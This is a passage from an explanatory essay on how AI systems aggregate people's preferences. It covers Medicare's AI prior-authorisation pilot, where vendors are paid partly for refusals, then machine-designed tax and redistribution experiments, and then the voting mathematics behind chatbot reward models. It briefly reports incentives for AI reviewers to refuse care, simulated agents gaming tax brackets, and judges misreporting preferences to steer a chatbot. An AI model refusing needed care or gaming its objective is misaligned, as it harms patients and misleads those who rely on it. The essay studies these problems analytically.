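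Audits of randomly chosen refusals would find such cases. If CMS re-examined 5% of refusals and charged the company $5,000 for each wrongful one it found, the expected charge for wrongly refusing Rosa would be $250. That is just enough to cancel the company's gain from refusing her if her doctor often challenges refusals. If her doctor rarely does, the $5,000 charge would have to rise to $16,100.

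CMS also argues that companies have reason to decide correctly the first time, because they get at most one payment per patient for a service and bear the cost of every repeated request. This is true when doctors keep resubmitting, but a doctor with too few staff to do so costs the company very little.

As another safeguard, CMS planned to let doctors skip the reviews from July 2026 if they had sent at least ten requests in an assessment period and the company had approved at least 90% of them. Companies may set a lower threshold but not a higher one. The exemption spares careful doctors paperwork and stops the company from earning anything by refusing care to their patients. But the company's decisions determine who qualifies, and two wrongful refusals would disqualify a doctor who had sent ten requests.

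### Evidence from the first months

In a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured the pilot's effect on the number of treatments. They compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, before the launch and during the first six months after it, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Relative to the other states, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. These figures imply a fall of about 16% for all the targeted services together. Some reports give a fall of about 20%, which is the figure for the services other than spinal injections.

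TechTarget also reports that the researchers found no significant change in services that did not need prior authorisation, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall. But Neprash stressed that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The count falls by one whether Sam or Rosa goes without treatment, and it also falls if a patient is still waiting when the six months end. Someone would have to examine the patients' records or follow their health afterwards to tell these cases apart.

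Refusal rates have the same limitation. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that federal and company officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first try. The rest could include unnecessary treatments, necessary treatments with missing paperwork, and errors. Cohere Health, which reviews requests in Texas, says it uses its technology to automate approvals and never to deny care.

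The number of refusals is uncertain. EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, while Financial Express attributes a figure of 5,944 to EFF. Both organisations say Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. This is a reason to examine its decisions, but many of the refusals could be correct, since CMS chose services it considered prone to waste.

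The evidence of delays is much clearer. EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson (2026) describes letters in which CMS questioned four of the six companies between January and March:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
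- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals.
- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, so CMS demanded a corrective plan.

CMS also required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the three-day limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). In an April survey, 16 hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

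The payment formula does not explain these delays well, because a company earns nothing from a request it leaves unanswered. Innovaccer even told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready. CMS started the pilot only about six months after announcing it, and the companies that replied to its letters mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.

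A refusal can hurt a patient even if the company later reverses it and earns nothing. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* describes Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state whose back pain left him unable to walk. Virtix refused his steroid injection after three weeks, and approval took another four. The reversal would normally cancel the company's payment, but under the formula the company pays no penalty for the seven weeks he waited.

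The same newsletter, which campaigns against the pilot, quotes records that EFF obtained, in which Medicare's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The warning is consistent with the formula and shows that the pilot's opponents were not the only people concerned about the payments. But the actuary was judging the incentive, and nobody has yet shown how many requests the companies refused because of it.

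### The agency's case

Unnecessary treatment can also harm people, because it exposes patients to risks without helping them, may leave them with part of the bill, and uses taxpayers' money that could pay for something better. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) puts Medicare's spending on low-value services in 2022 at an estimated $5.8 billion. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each treatment, so Sam's doctor has a financial reason to recommend treatment that won't help him. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, says in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* that the aim is to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors, not to deny care.

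Skin substitutes are the agency's best example. A government inspector general warned that Medicare's spending on them had risen by nearly 700% in two years. Financial Express, citing the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that this spending was $10.3 billion in 2024, or 83% of what traditional Medicare spent on all the services in the pilot. The average cost per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

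But KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* points out that most of this growth came from higher prices, which prior authorisation does not lower. CMS has separately standardised what Medicare pays for skin substitutes nationwide. That can save money on every treatment, including those patients need, without paying anyone to refuse care.

CMS also hopes that software will make decisions faster. Some private insurers told it that they could approve requests almost instantly when the coverage rules were clear. CMS could get faster decisions without paying for refusals. It already pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews. If it paid the AI companies a flat fee for each decision, they would have no reason to prefer refusing. They would also have less reason to look for waste, so CMS would need audits that penalise wrongful approvals as well as wrongful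 refusals.

An agent with a cost-benefit objective would score a refusal as the money saved minus the treatment's value to the patient. If the $4,000 treatment is worth $10,000 to Rosa and nothing to Sam, refusing Rosa scores −$6,000 and refusing Sam scores $4,000. Medicare does not know what the treatment is worth to each patient, but its coverage rules are a rough substitute. Paying companies for applying those rules correctly would come closer to this objective than paying them for the spending they avoid.

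### Congress and the pilot's future

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching the pilot to Congress before the notice took effect. On June 9 the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment that would bar CMS from spending federal money on WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution by Senator Ron Wyden to repeal the pilot.

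The House spending bill then stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. Hanson reports that this law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the pilot's funding. Democrats, who have led the Senate attempts to repeal the pilot, take control of both chambers on January 3.

In November the pilot was still operating in all six states, and CMS may add more services and regions. An internal plan from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. If CMS kept the same formula, the companies would earn more for each refusal of the most expensive additions. Some patients who need these services could not safely wait for a second request.

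## Taxes and redistribution designed by a machine

Like the payments to Medicare's reviewers, taxes change what people do, and if people work less, there is less to share out. An agent that designs a tax therefore has to predict how people will respond before it can score the result.

In two experiments published in 2022, a machine learned to set taxes or redistribute money. In the first, the researchers wrote the objective and tested the taxes on simulated workers. In the second, people played a game for real money and voted on how the machine shared it out.

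### A simulated economy

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a small virtual world where four or ten software workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more coins per house. Without being programmed to specialise, the less skilled builders learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy them and build.

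Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of a year, a planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation later divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can observe trades but not skill. A worker with C coins who has done an amount of labour L has a utility of

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) − L

As in the clinic and road example, a higher η means that extra coins lose their worth faster.

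The planner and the workers both use reinforcement learning, at two levels. The workers learn which actions bring them the most utility under the current taxes, and the planner learns which taxes bring the highest score once the workers have responded. Training can easily go wrong early on, because workers who face high taxes before they have learned to earn much may stop working. The researchers therefore phased in the utility lost by working first and then the taxes, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

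The workers learned to reduce their tax bills by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 60% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 80. High earners in the simulation did this, but not under a version of the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income.

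### Comparison with the Saez formula

The planner's main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on an extra dollar at a given income to

τ = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. The number a compares the people around that income, whom a higher rate would discourage from earning more, with the people above it, who would simply pay more tax. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income falls when the share they keep falls by 1%. If G is 0.4 and a is 1.5, the rate is 31% when the elasticity is 0.87 and 12% when it is 3.

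Zheng and colleagues first tried a simpler economy in which each worker decides once how much to work and nobody trades. The formula is optimal there, and the planner learned nearly the same tax rates, which is a useful check on the method. In the full simulation, the planner scored higher than the formula on both objectives they tried.

| Planner's objective | Gain over Saez with 4 workers | Gain with 10 workers |
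|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of utilities | 8% | 2% |
| Equality × productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

An earlier version of *The AI Economist* (2020) had reported a 16% gain on the second objective.

The researchers tried many elasticities in the formula and used the one that scored best, which was about 3, although a standard statistical estimate from the workers' incomes was 0.87. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, however, a higher tax on the best builder made that worker buy less wood and stone, so prices fell and the poorest workers earned less, even though their incomes were far below the bracket where the tax rose.

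The gain was smaller with ten workers than with four. A single builder has less influence on prices in a bigger market, so the gain might shrink further in an economy of millions, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The percentages for utility are also hard to interpret, because adding the same constant to everyone's utility would change them without changing which tax is best. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for real tax policy.

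### What the planner's objective rewards

Zheng and colleagues call their first objective utilitarian, but it weights each worker's utility in inverse proportion to their income before tax. With logarithmic utility and equal weights, an extra dollar would count ten times as much for Ana, on $10,000 a year, as for Cleo, on $100,000. These weights would make it count 100 times as much.

The second objective, as the preprint of *The AI Economist* (2021) defines it, uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount:

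S = (1 − Gini × n/(n − 1)) × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the number of coins worker i has after tax. With four workers in order from poorest to richest, multiplying this out gives

S = 2x₁ + 1.33x₂ + 0.67x₃ + 0 × x₄

The richest worker's coins do not count towards the score. Suppose the four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, for a score of about 67. If a tax destroyed 70 of the richest worker's coins and gave nothing to anyone else, the total would fall from 200 to 130, equality would rise from 0.33 to 0.51, and the score would still be about 67. In practice, the planner has some reason to leave those coins alone, because the richest worker buys materials from the others and pays tax. The score also leaves out labour, so a tax that got everyone to work to exhaustion could raise it.

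The two objectives led to similar taxes with four workers but different ones with ten. With ten, rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity. This may be because an objective that ignores effort gives the planner more reason to encourage work, but Zheng and colleagues think the simulated economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation. Of the existing taxes, the Saez tax always beat the US schedule on weighted utility but often lost to it on equality times productivity.

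Some of the learned taxes look strange. In the four-worker economy, rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), whose team includes people who worked on each of the 2022 experiments, report in their review of this research, *Deep mechanism design*, that the AI Economist set rates above 50% at every income and up to 80% on lower incomes. They doubt that such a policy would be politically acceptable. High rates on low incomes did not necessarily make poor workers worse off, because everyone received an equal share of the revenue. Someone who earned 10 coins and paid 8 in tax would still gain if that share was 20, but the workers had no say in whether this was a good arrangement.

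### A scheme trained to win votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a machine trained to share out money the way people would vote for. Groups of four played an investment game online. Suppose Tara receives 10 coins each round, and Umar, Vera and Will receive 4 each. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a referee divides it among the players.

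The researchers compared the machine with three standard ways of dividing the fund. The table shows what each player would have at the end of a round if Tara contributed 5 coins and the others each contributed all 4 of theirs.

| Scheme | Divides the fund | Tara | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 13.0 | 6.4 |
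| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their coins each player contributed | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The liberal egalitarian scheme is best for the three poorer players if Tara keeps contributing. But she would have had 10 coins if she had contributed nothing. The others would then have had only their own money to share and would have got 6.4 coins each, the same as under the libertarian scheme. In the experiment, richer players contributed less under the liberal egalitarian scheme when the others were poorer. Under the strict egalitarian scheme, each coin contributed returns only 0.4 coins to the player who gave it, and contributions fell over the ten rounds.

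Training a machine on live players would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues used about 4,000 records from earlier games to train neural networks that imitated people's play. Each simulated player voted for scheme A over scheme B with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4 × (r_A − r_B)))

Here r is the player's payout from the fund each round divided by the coins they were given that round, added up over ten rounds. The machine adjusted its scheme to win as many of these votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which had won a simulated tournament.

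New groups of people in the United Kingdom and the United States then tried the machine's scheme. One player always received 10 coins a round and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. They played ten rounds under the machine's scheme and ten under a rival scheme, in random order, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

| Rival | Votes for the machine's scheme | Share |
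|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Scheme trained on rational simulated players | 421 of 736 | 57% |

The third result is less secure than the others. The breakdown by endowment in Koster and colleagues' preprint adds up to 1,768 votes, which would lower the share to 54%. The machine's scheme won 65% of votes when everyone received 10 coins, but only 44% when the poorer players received 2. The researchers combined the 2-coin group with the next most unequal one and reported no reliable difference. But the published test was one-sided and could detect only a win, so the machine's scheme may really have been less popular where inequality was greatest.

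The machine's scheme resembled the liberal egalitarian one, since it rewarded players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The researchers also trained 61 people as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The machine's scheme won 62% of the votes against theirs. The human referees were less willing to withhold money from the richest player, and they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing generously.

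A tax that works on the AI Economist's workers, which are software designed to maximise their own utility, may not work on people. The scheme trained on rational players shows why. It paid out mainly to the three poorer players, so the richest one soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. It did as well as the other scheme only when all four players started with the same amount.

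### What a vote leaves out

As in the vote between the clinic and the road, the players' votes show which scheme they prefer but not by how much. The simulated votes also lose information about the strength of a preference. A lead of 3 in r wins a player's vote 98.5% of the time, so raising the lead to 30 can add at most 1.5 percentage points, and the machine gains more by persuading an undecided player.

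The voting formula also gives priority to the poor. One more coin is half of a 2-coin endowment but a tenth of Tara's, so when a vote is close, that coin does five times as much to win over the poorer player. Logarithmic utility would imply the same ratio. Here, though, the priority comes from how players voted in earlier games, and they were not necessarily expressing a view about fairness. When the researchers asked players about the two referees after the vote, the best predictor of a player's choice was which referee they expected to make them personally better off.

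The machine maximised the total number of votes, although Koster and colleagues describe their objective as winning a majority. Each scheme's chance of being played again equalled its share of the group's votes. If Tara were outvoted three to one, her preferred scheme would still have a 25% chance of being played again, whereas it would have no chance if a government simply adopted the winning scheme.

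Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could let a majority override a minority. They argue that this problem is less serious when dividing wealth, because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. For other uses, they suggest adding terms that protect minorities to the objective, much as laws do.

This reply works better for rich minorities than for poor ones. Tara holds 10 of the group's 22 coins, so the others lose a lot if they drive her to stop contributing. If three players instead had 10 coins each and the fourth had 2, the majority could pay the fourth player nothing and lose little when he stopped contributing. A term added to the objective could protect him, but somebody would have to write it. Koster and colleagues say their method relieves researchers of choosing an objective, yet they still had to decide who votes, how to count the votes and which rivals to include.

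*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to the name "Democratic AI" and calls the method essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. Tacchetti and colleagues concede that training on votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and political leadership. Koster and colleagues want elected people to decide whether to adopt anything a machine designs, and never proposed that machines should govern.

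The stakes were also small, at most £8 for a game that took 20 to 30 minutes. Chance decided who received 10 coins, so Tara had not earned hers, and she might defend a salary more fiercely. The players learned how each scheme worked only by playing under it, whereas politicians and newspapers explain and debate real taxes. Koster and colleagues accept that people might respond differently if someone explained the schemes in words, or if they knew a machine had designed one.

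### Planners since 2022

Tacchetti and colleagues later removed some of the human choices with HCMD-zero, a method that needs no hand-designed rival. It starts with a random scheme. People play under it twice and vote for the game they preferred. The researchers use these votes to train simulated voters, use the simulated voters to train a better scheme, and repeat the process with new players. After about seven cycles, the resulting scheme was more popular than strong schemes designed by people.

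*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* went back to an objective written by researchers. The machine was trained to maximise the players' total return in a game where a shared resource can run out, and it learned to share more equally when the resource was plentiful. With new groups of people, it produced higher returns, less inequality and fewer excluded players than the standard schemes. Maximising the total happened to promote equality in this game, but it may not where a few people produce most of the income.

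*TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model to set taxes in a simulated economy. Its taxes produced the best outcome of the four systems tested, ahead of the Saez formula, because they increased equality with little loss of productivity.

*LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models for both the planner and the workers. Each worker has a persona, such as an entrepreneur who dislikes redistribution or a public servant content with moderate taxes. The planner proposes rates for brackets based on the US federal ones, waits a simulated tax year while the workers adapt, and then revises the rates based on the results. The planner's weights stay fixed, so it learns only from the history it is given. The planner reached about the same total welfare as the Saez formula. Since the two studies simulated different economies, their results do not show which planner is better.

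Personas let a planner take into account that people may respond to the same tax for different reasons. But a simulated entrepreneur's dislike of tax is generated by a language model, and real entrepreneurs may feel differently. Koster and colleagues based their simulated players on records of real games and then tested the scheme on new people. Simulated taxpayers need a similar check, for example against how much real people's incomes changed after past tax reforms.

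## A language model trained on many people's comparisons

Koster and colleagues used a curve to turn a difference between two payouts into the probability of a vote. Companies that train chatbots use the same curve in reverse, to turn votes on which of two answers is better into a score for each answer. The chatbot then learns to write answers with high scores, so how votes are turned into scores determines whose preferences it serves.

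### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a human judge picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The developer then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly, while keeping its writing fairly close to what it was before. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

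If r(X) and r(Y) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a judge prefers X is

P(X beats Y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The formula describes a single judge who sometimes makes mistakes, but the choices come from many judges who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The judge's identity is usually missing, so the reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. A developer who maximises that score is using a social welfare function, even if nobody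 meant to choose one.

### Sixty judges against forty

Suppose 60 judges each gain 4 units of utility if the chatbot gives answer X instead of Y, and 40 judges each gain 10 from Y instead of X. Each judge's choices follow the formula, with their own utilities in place of the scores. The first group chooses X 98% of the time and the second almost never does, so X wins 59% of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores X 0.36 higher than Y. But Y brings a total gain of 400 and X brings 240, so the average judge would be 1.6 units better off with Y.

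| Gain to each of the sixty from X | Gain to each of the forty from Y | Total gains, X to Y | Comparisons X wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 60 to 400 | 44% |
| 4 | 10 | 240 to 400 | 59% |
| 4 | 100 | 240 to 4,000 | 59% |
| 8 | 10 | 480 to 400 | 60% |

The first row shows that noisy choices carry some information about strength of preference. Judges who gain only 1 from X choose it just 73% of the time, so Y wins. But once a preference is fairly strong, choices no longer show how strong it is, as in the simulated votes on sharing money, so raising the forty's gain from 10 to 100 changes nothing. When the forty gain 10 each, X wins the comparisons if the sixty gain more than about 1.6 each, but it has the higher total gain only if they gain more than 6.7 each.

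Even the first row depends on an interpersonal comparison, the assumption that equal gains make all judges equally reliable. If the sixty were in a hurry, a gain of 4 might influence their choices only as much as a gain of 1 does in the table, and careful readers would appear to care more. X would then win only 44% of comparisons and lose overall, although the sixty would benefit from it as much as before.

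### A Borda count

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers the judges see. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if judges compare every pair equally often and the reward model can give any answer any score, the model ranks answers by their average share of wins against the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

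Suppose the developer adds a third answer, Z. The sixty rank the answers X, Y, Z and the forty rank them Y, Z, X. To keep the numbers simple, suppose judges no longer make mistakes.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. This breaks Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. Here the extra answer helps Y, which has the higher total utility, but in other cases it could help the answer with the lower total.

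The sixty could make X win by lying. If they claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and Z's would rise to 50%, leaving X first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judges who want to influence a chatbot have this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

Pooling people's comparisons does no harm if the differences between judges are like random noise of the same kind for every answer, because the resulting ranking then matches average utility. Pooling goes wrong when an answer matters a great deal to a few people. In one published example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This benefits most users slightly, but some poorer students lose information they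 needed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons that leave out who made them. But they don't think average utility is always the better guide. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which is bad for students who need a grant but useful if a few judges are fanatics.

Their proposed remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tried this on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some judges had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. When they scored each answer near the bottom of its estimated range, one version of their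 model preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, and it was almost as good as the standard model at recognising helpful answers. Like maximin, this rule judges an answer from the least favourable point of view.

### How much utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly a training method can serve the average user. A method's distortion is

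distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility the method delivers

in the worst case over all possible groups of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get only half of what was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β measures how reliably judges choose the answer they prefer. If a judge picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

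Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 2.3% of judges get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. At a β of 4.6, the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every answer wins half its comparisons. The special answer has an average utility of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, but a developer with one comparison from each judge cannot tell which answer is special, and a guess among many answers will nearly always miss it.

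The ratio in this example is 2.34, and Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion than

D = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

when each judge makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. Nash learning from human feedback, which other researchers had proposed earlier, achieves exactly this guarantee. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a mixture of answers and try to win as many comparisons as possible. The language model learns a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. If three answers beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, it gives each a third of the time.

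| Method | Distortion if the model may change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | D | D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Standard method | Above D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The exponential result comes from cases like this one. Suppose a question has a brilliant answer, a mediocre one and an odd one. Nearly all judges rate them 1, 0.1 and 0, but one judge in 5,000 gives the odd answer 1 and the others 0. If β is 10, the odd answer beats the brilliant one slightly more often than the mediocre answer does, because the rare judge who likes it always chooses it. If nearly all comparisons involve the brilliant answer, the odd one gets a higher score than the mediocre one. Suppose also that the original model almost never wrote the brilliant answer and that training cannot change the model enough to make it do so.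 The standard method then chooses the odd answer, though the mediocre one's average rating is 500 times higher.

This happens only if the brilliant answer appears in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as either of the others. The case proves that the standard method has no good general guarantee, but it doesn't show that ordinary training goes this wrong. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the standard method can be when judges compare answers in the proportions in which the original model writes them.

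Nash learning also fails to maximise total utility in the example of the sixty and the forty. It always chooses X because X beats Y, although total utility would be 1.67 times higher with Y. When the developer added Z, the standard method switched to Y, but Nash learning would still choose X because X beats both Y and Z. Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than the standard method, but it doesn't always give a better result.

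A good average can also hide a badly served group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap, by letting the model answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. They tested this by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with their method, 1.12 when the coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning chooses a single mixture for everyone, and it served its worst-off group less well than random choice did.

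### Answers that every judge prefers

Distortion depends on utilities that nobody can observe directly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) instead tests training methods against two conditions that use only rankings. The first, which the paper calls Pareto optimality, is Arrow's condition about unanimous preferences. The second is that the scores should follow the majority's choices whenever those choices form a ranking without cycles. The Borda count satisfies the first but not the second. In the example with Z, majorities rank the answers X, Y, Z, yet Y gets the highest score.

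Ge and colleagues study reward models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They assume that each judge ranks answers by the same kind of sum, with that judge's own weights. Under this restriction, Bradley–Terry training can violate both conditions, so an answer can score higher than one that every judge prefers.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens with an example involving only one judge. Suppose the judge weighs two features, giving accuracy a weight of 0.5 and warmth a weight of 1. The total size of the reward model's weights is limited.

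| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Judge's score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The judge prefers A to both other answers and slightly prefers C to B. Predicting the two choices that involve A matters most, because A differs so much from B and C. Training therefore puts almost all the weight on accuracy, and C scores lower than B. With several judges, disagreement alone keeps the weights small without an explicit limit, because training heavily penalises a large gap in scores whenever a judge chooses the lower-scoring answer.

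Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, including scores based on polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. They show that it holds for weighted sums in an idealised setting, where the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly and the answers in every pair differ by the same amount. Ge and colleagues instead change the voting rule to one that favours answers that beat many others by majority vote, as far as weighted sums allow, and never overrides a unanimous preference.

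These proofs show that failures are possible, but not that they are common. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a large group of judges will rarely be unanimous. They think the condition matters more when a developer scores answers against a few written principles, such as honesty and harmlessness, and treats each principle as a judge. An answer could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

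### Asking what an improvement is worth

Another solution is to ask judges how much better an answer is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two models that differ on three questions. One corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other makes two small improvements in style, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons out of three. The paper proves that a method that uses only which answer is better cannot always find the better model, because the same choices fit different views of which questions matter most.

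They therefore asked judges for their willingness to pay. Each judge saw a question with two answers, put the better one on top and typed the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other, though no money was charged. Some judges instead rated each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The five judges, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, were paid about $15 an hour and made more than 25,000 judgements. They reported that stating an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer.

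The reward model then learns scores whose differences match the stated amounts. If wᵢ is the amount for moving from answer yᵢ to the better answer zᵢ, training minimises

(r(z₁) − r(y₁) − w₁)² + (r(z₂) − r(y₂) − w₂)² + …

Minimising squared errors recovers averages. If the sixty and the forty could report their gains truthfully on a common scale, Y would lead by 1.6 and the chatbot would give Y.

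In the first experiment, judges compared two models that differed on only three questions, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. However, Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the difference probably looks larger than it is.

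They also used each method to train a small language model on the full data. They had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sort the test comparisons by whether they involved a difference of substance or of style.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the answer the judge preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
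| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a standard set of prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As one would hope, training on amounts lowered accuracy on style and raised it where judges cared more. But both methods predicted the judges' choices little better than a coin toss. The first row also changes a lot depending on how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. One setting gave 50% and 65%, and another gave 34% for both. The idea is promising, but these results are too unstable to show how much it helps.

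### The same budget for every judge

Willingness to pay rises with wealth, as the pollution rules showed. Suppose each of two improvements would benefit Ana and Cleo equally, and the second is four times as valuable to them as the first. Ana might offer $1 for the first and $4 for the second, while Cleo, who has ten times the income, might offer $10 and $40. If the developer averaged their offers, Cleo would have ten times as much influence as Ana.

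Whitfill and Slocum divided each judge's amounts by that judge's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. This would make Ana's and Cleo's answers identical. A caption in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* describes judges dividing a fixed budget across all the questions, but the instructions described in the paper set no budget, and the paper lists the idea as future work.

A budget of 100 tokens each would do the same, since both women would spend 20 on the first improvement and 80 on the second. But the tokens must have no other use. If judges could keep unspent money, Ana would have more reason to save hers, and wealth would affect the answers again.

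Either method removes the effect of wealth, but it also removes real differences in how much people have at stake. If Ana relied on the chatbot for medical advice and Cleo used it for crosswords, the improvements might matter ten times as much to Ana as to Cleo, yet Ana would still spend 20 and 80, because a budget only shows how much each question matters to her relative to the others. If the only question were whether to give X or Y, every judge would spend the whole budget on it, and the agent would only be counting votes, as it was when it scored the clinic and the road from 0 to 1.

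Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of this problem by using the judges to measure what the developer wants, so they do not claim to combine different people's interests. That may be enough for a company improving a product, but a town that wanted a chatbot for all its residents would still have to decide how to compare Ana's gains with Cleo's.

### When everyone prefers the worse answer

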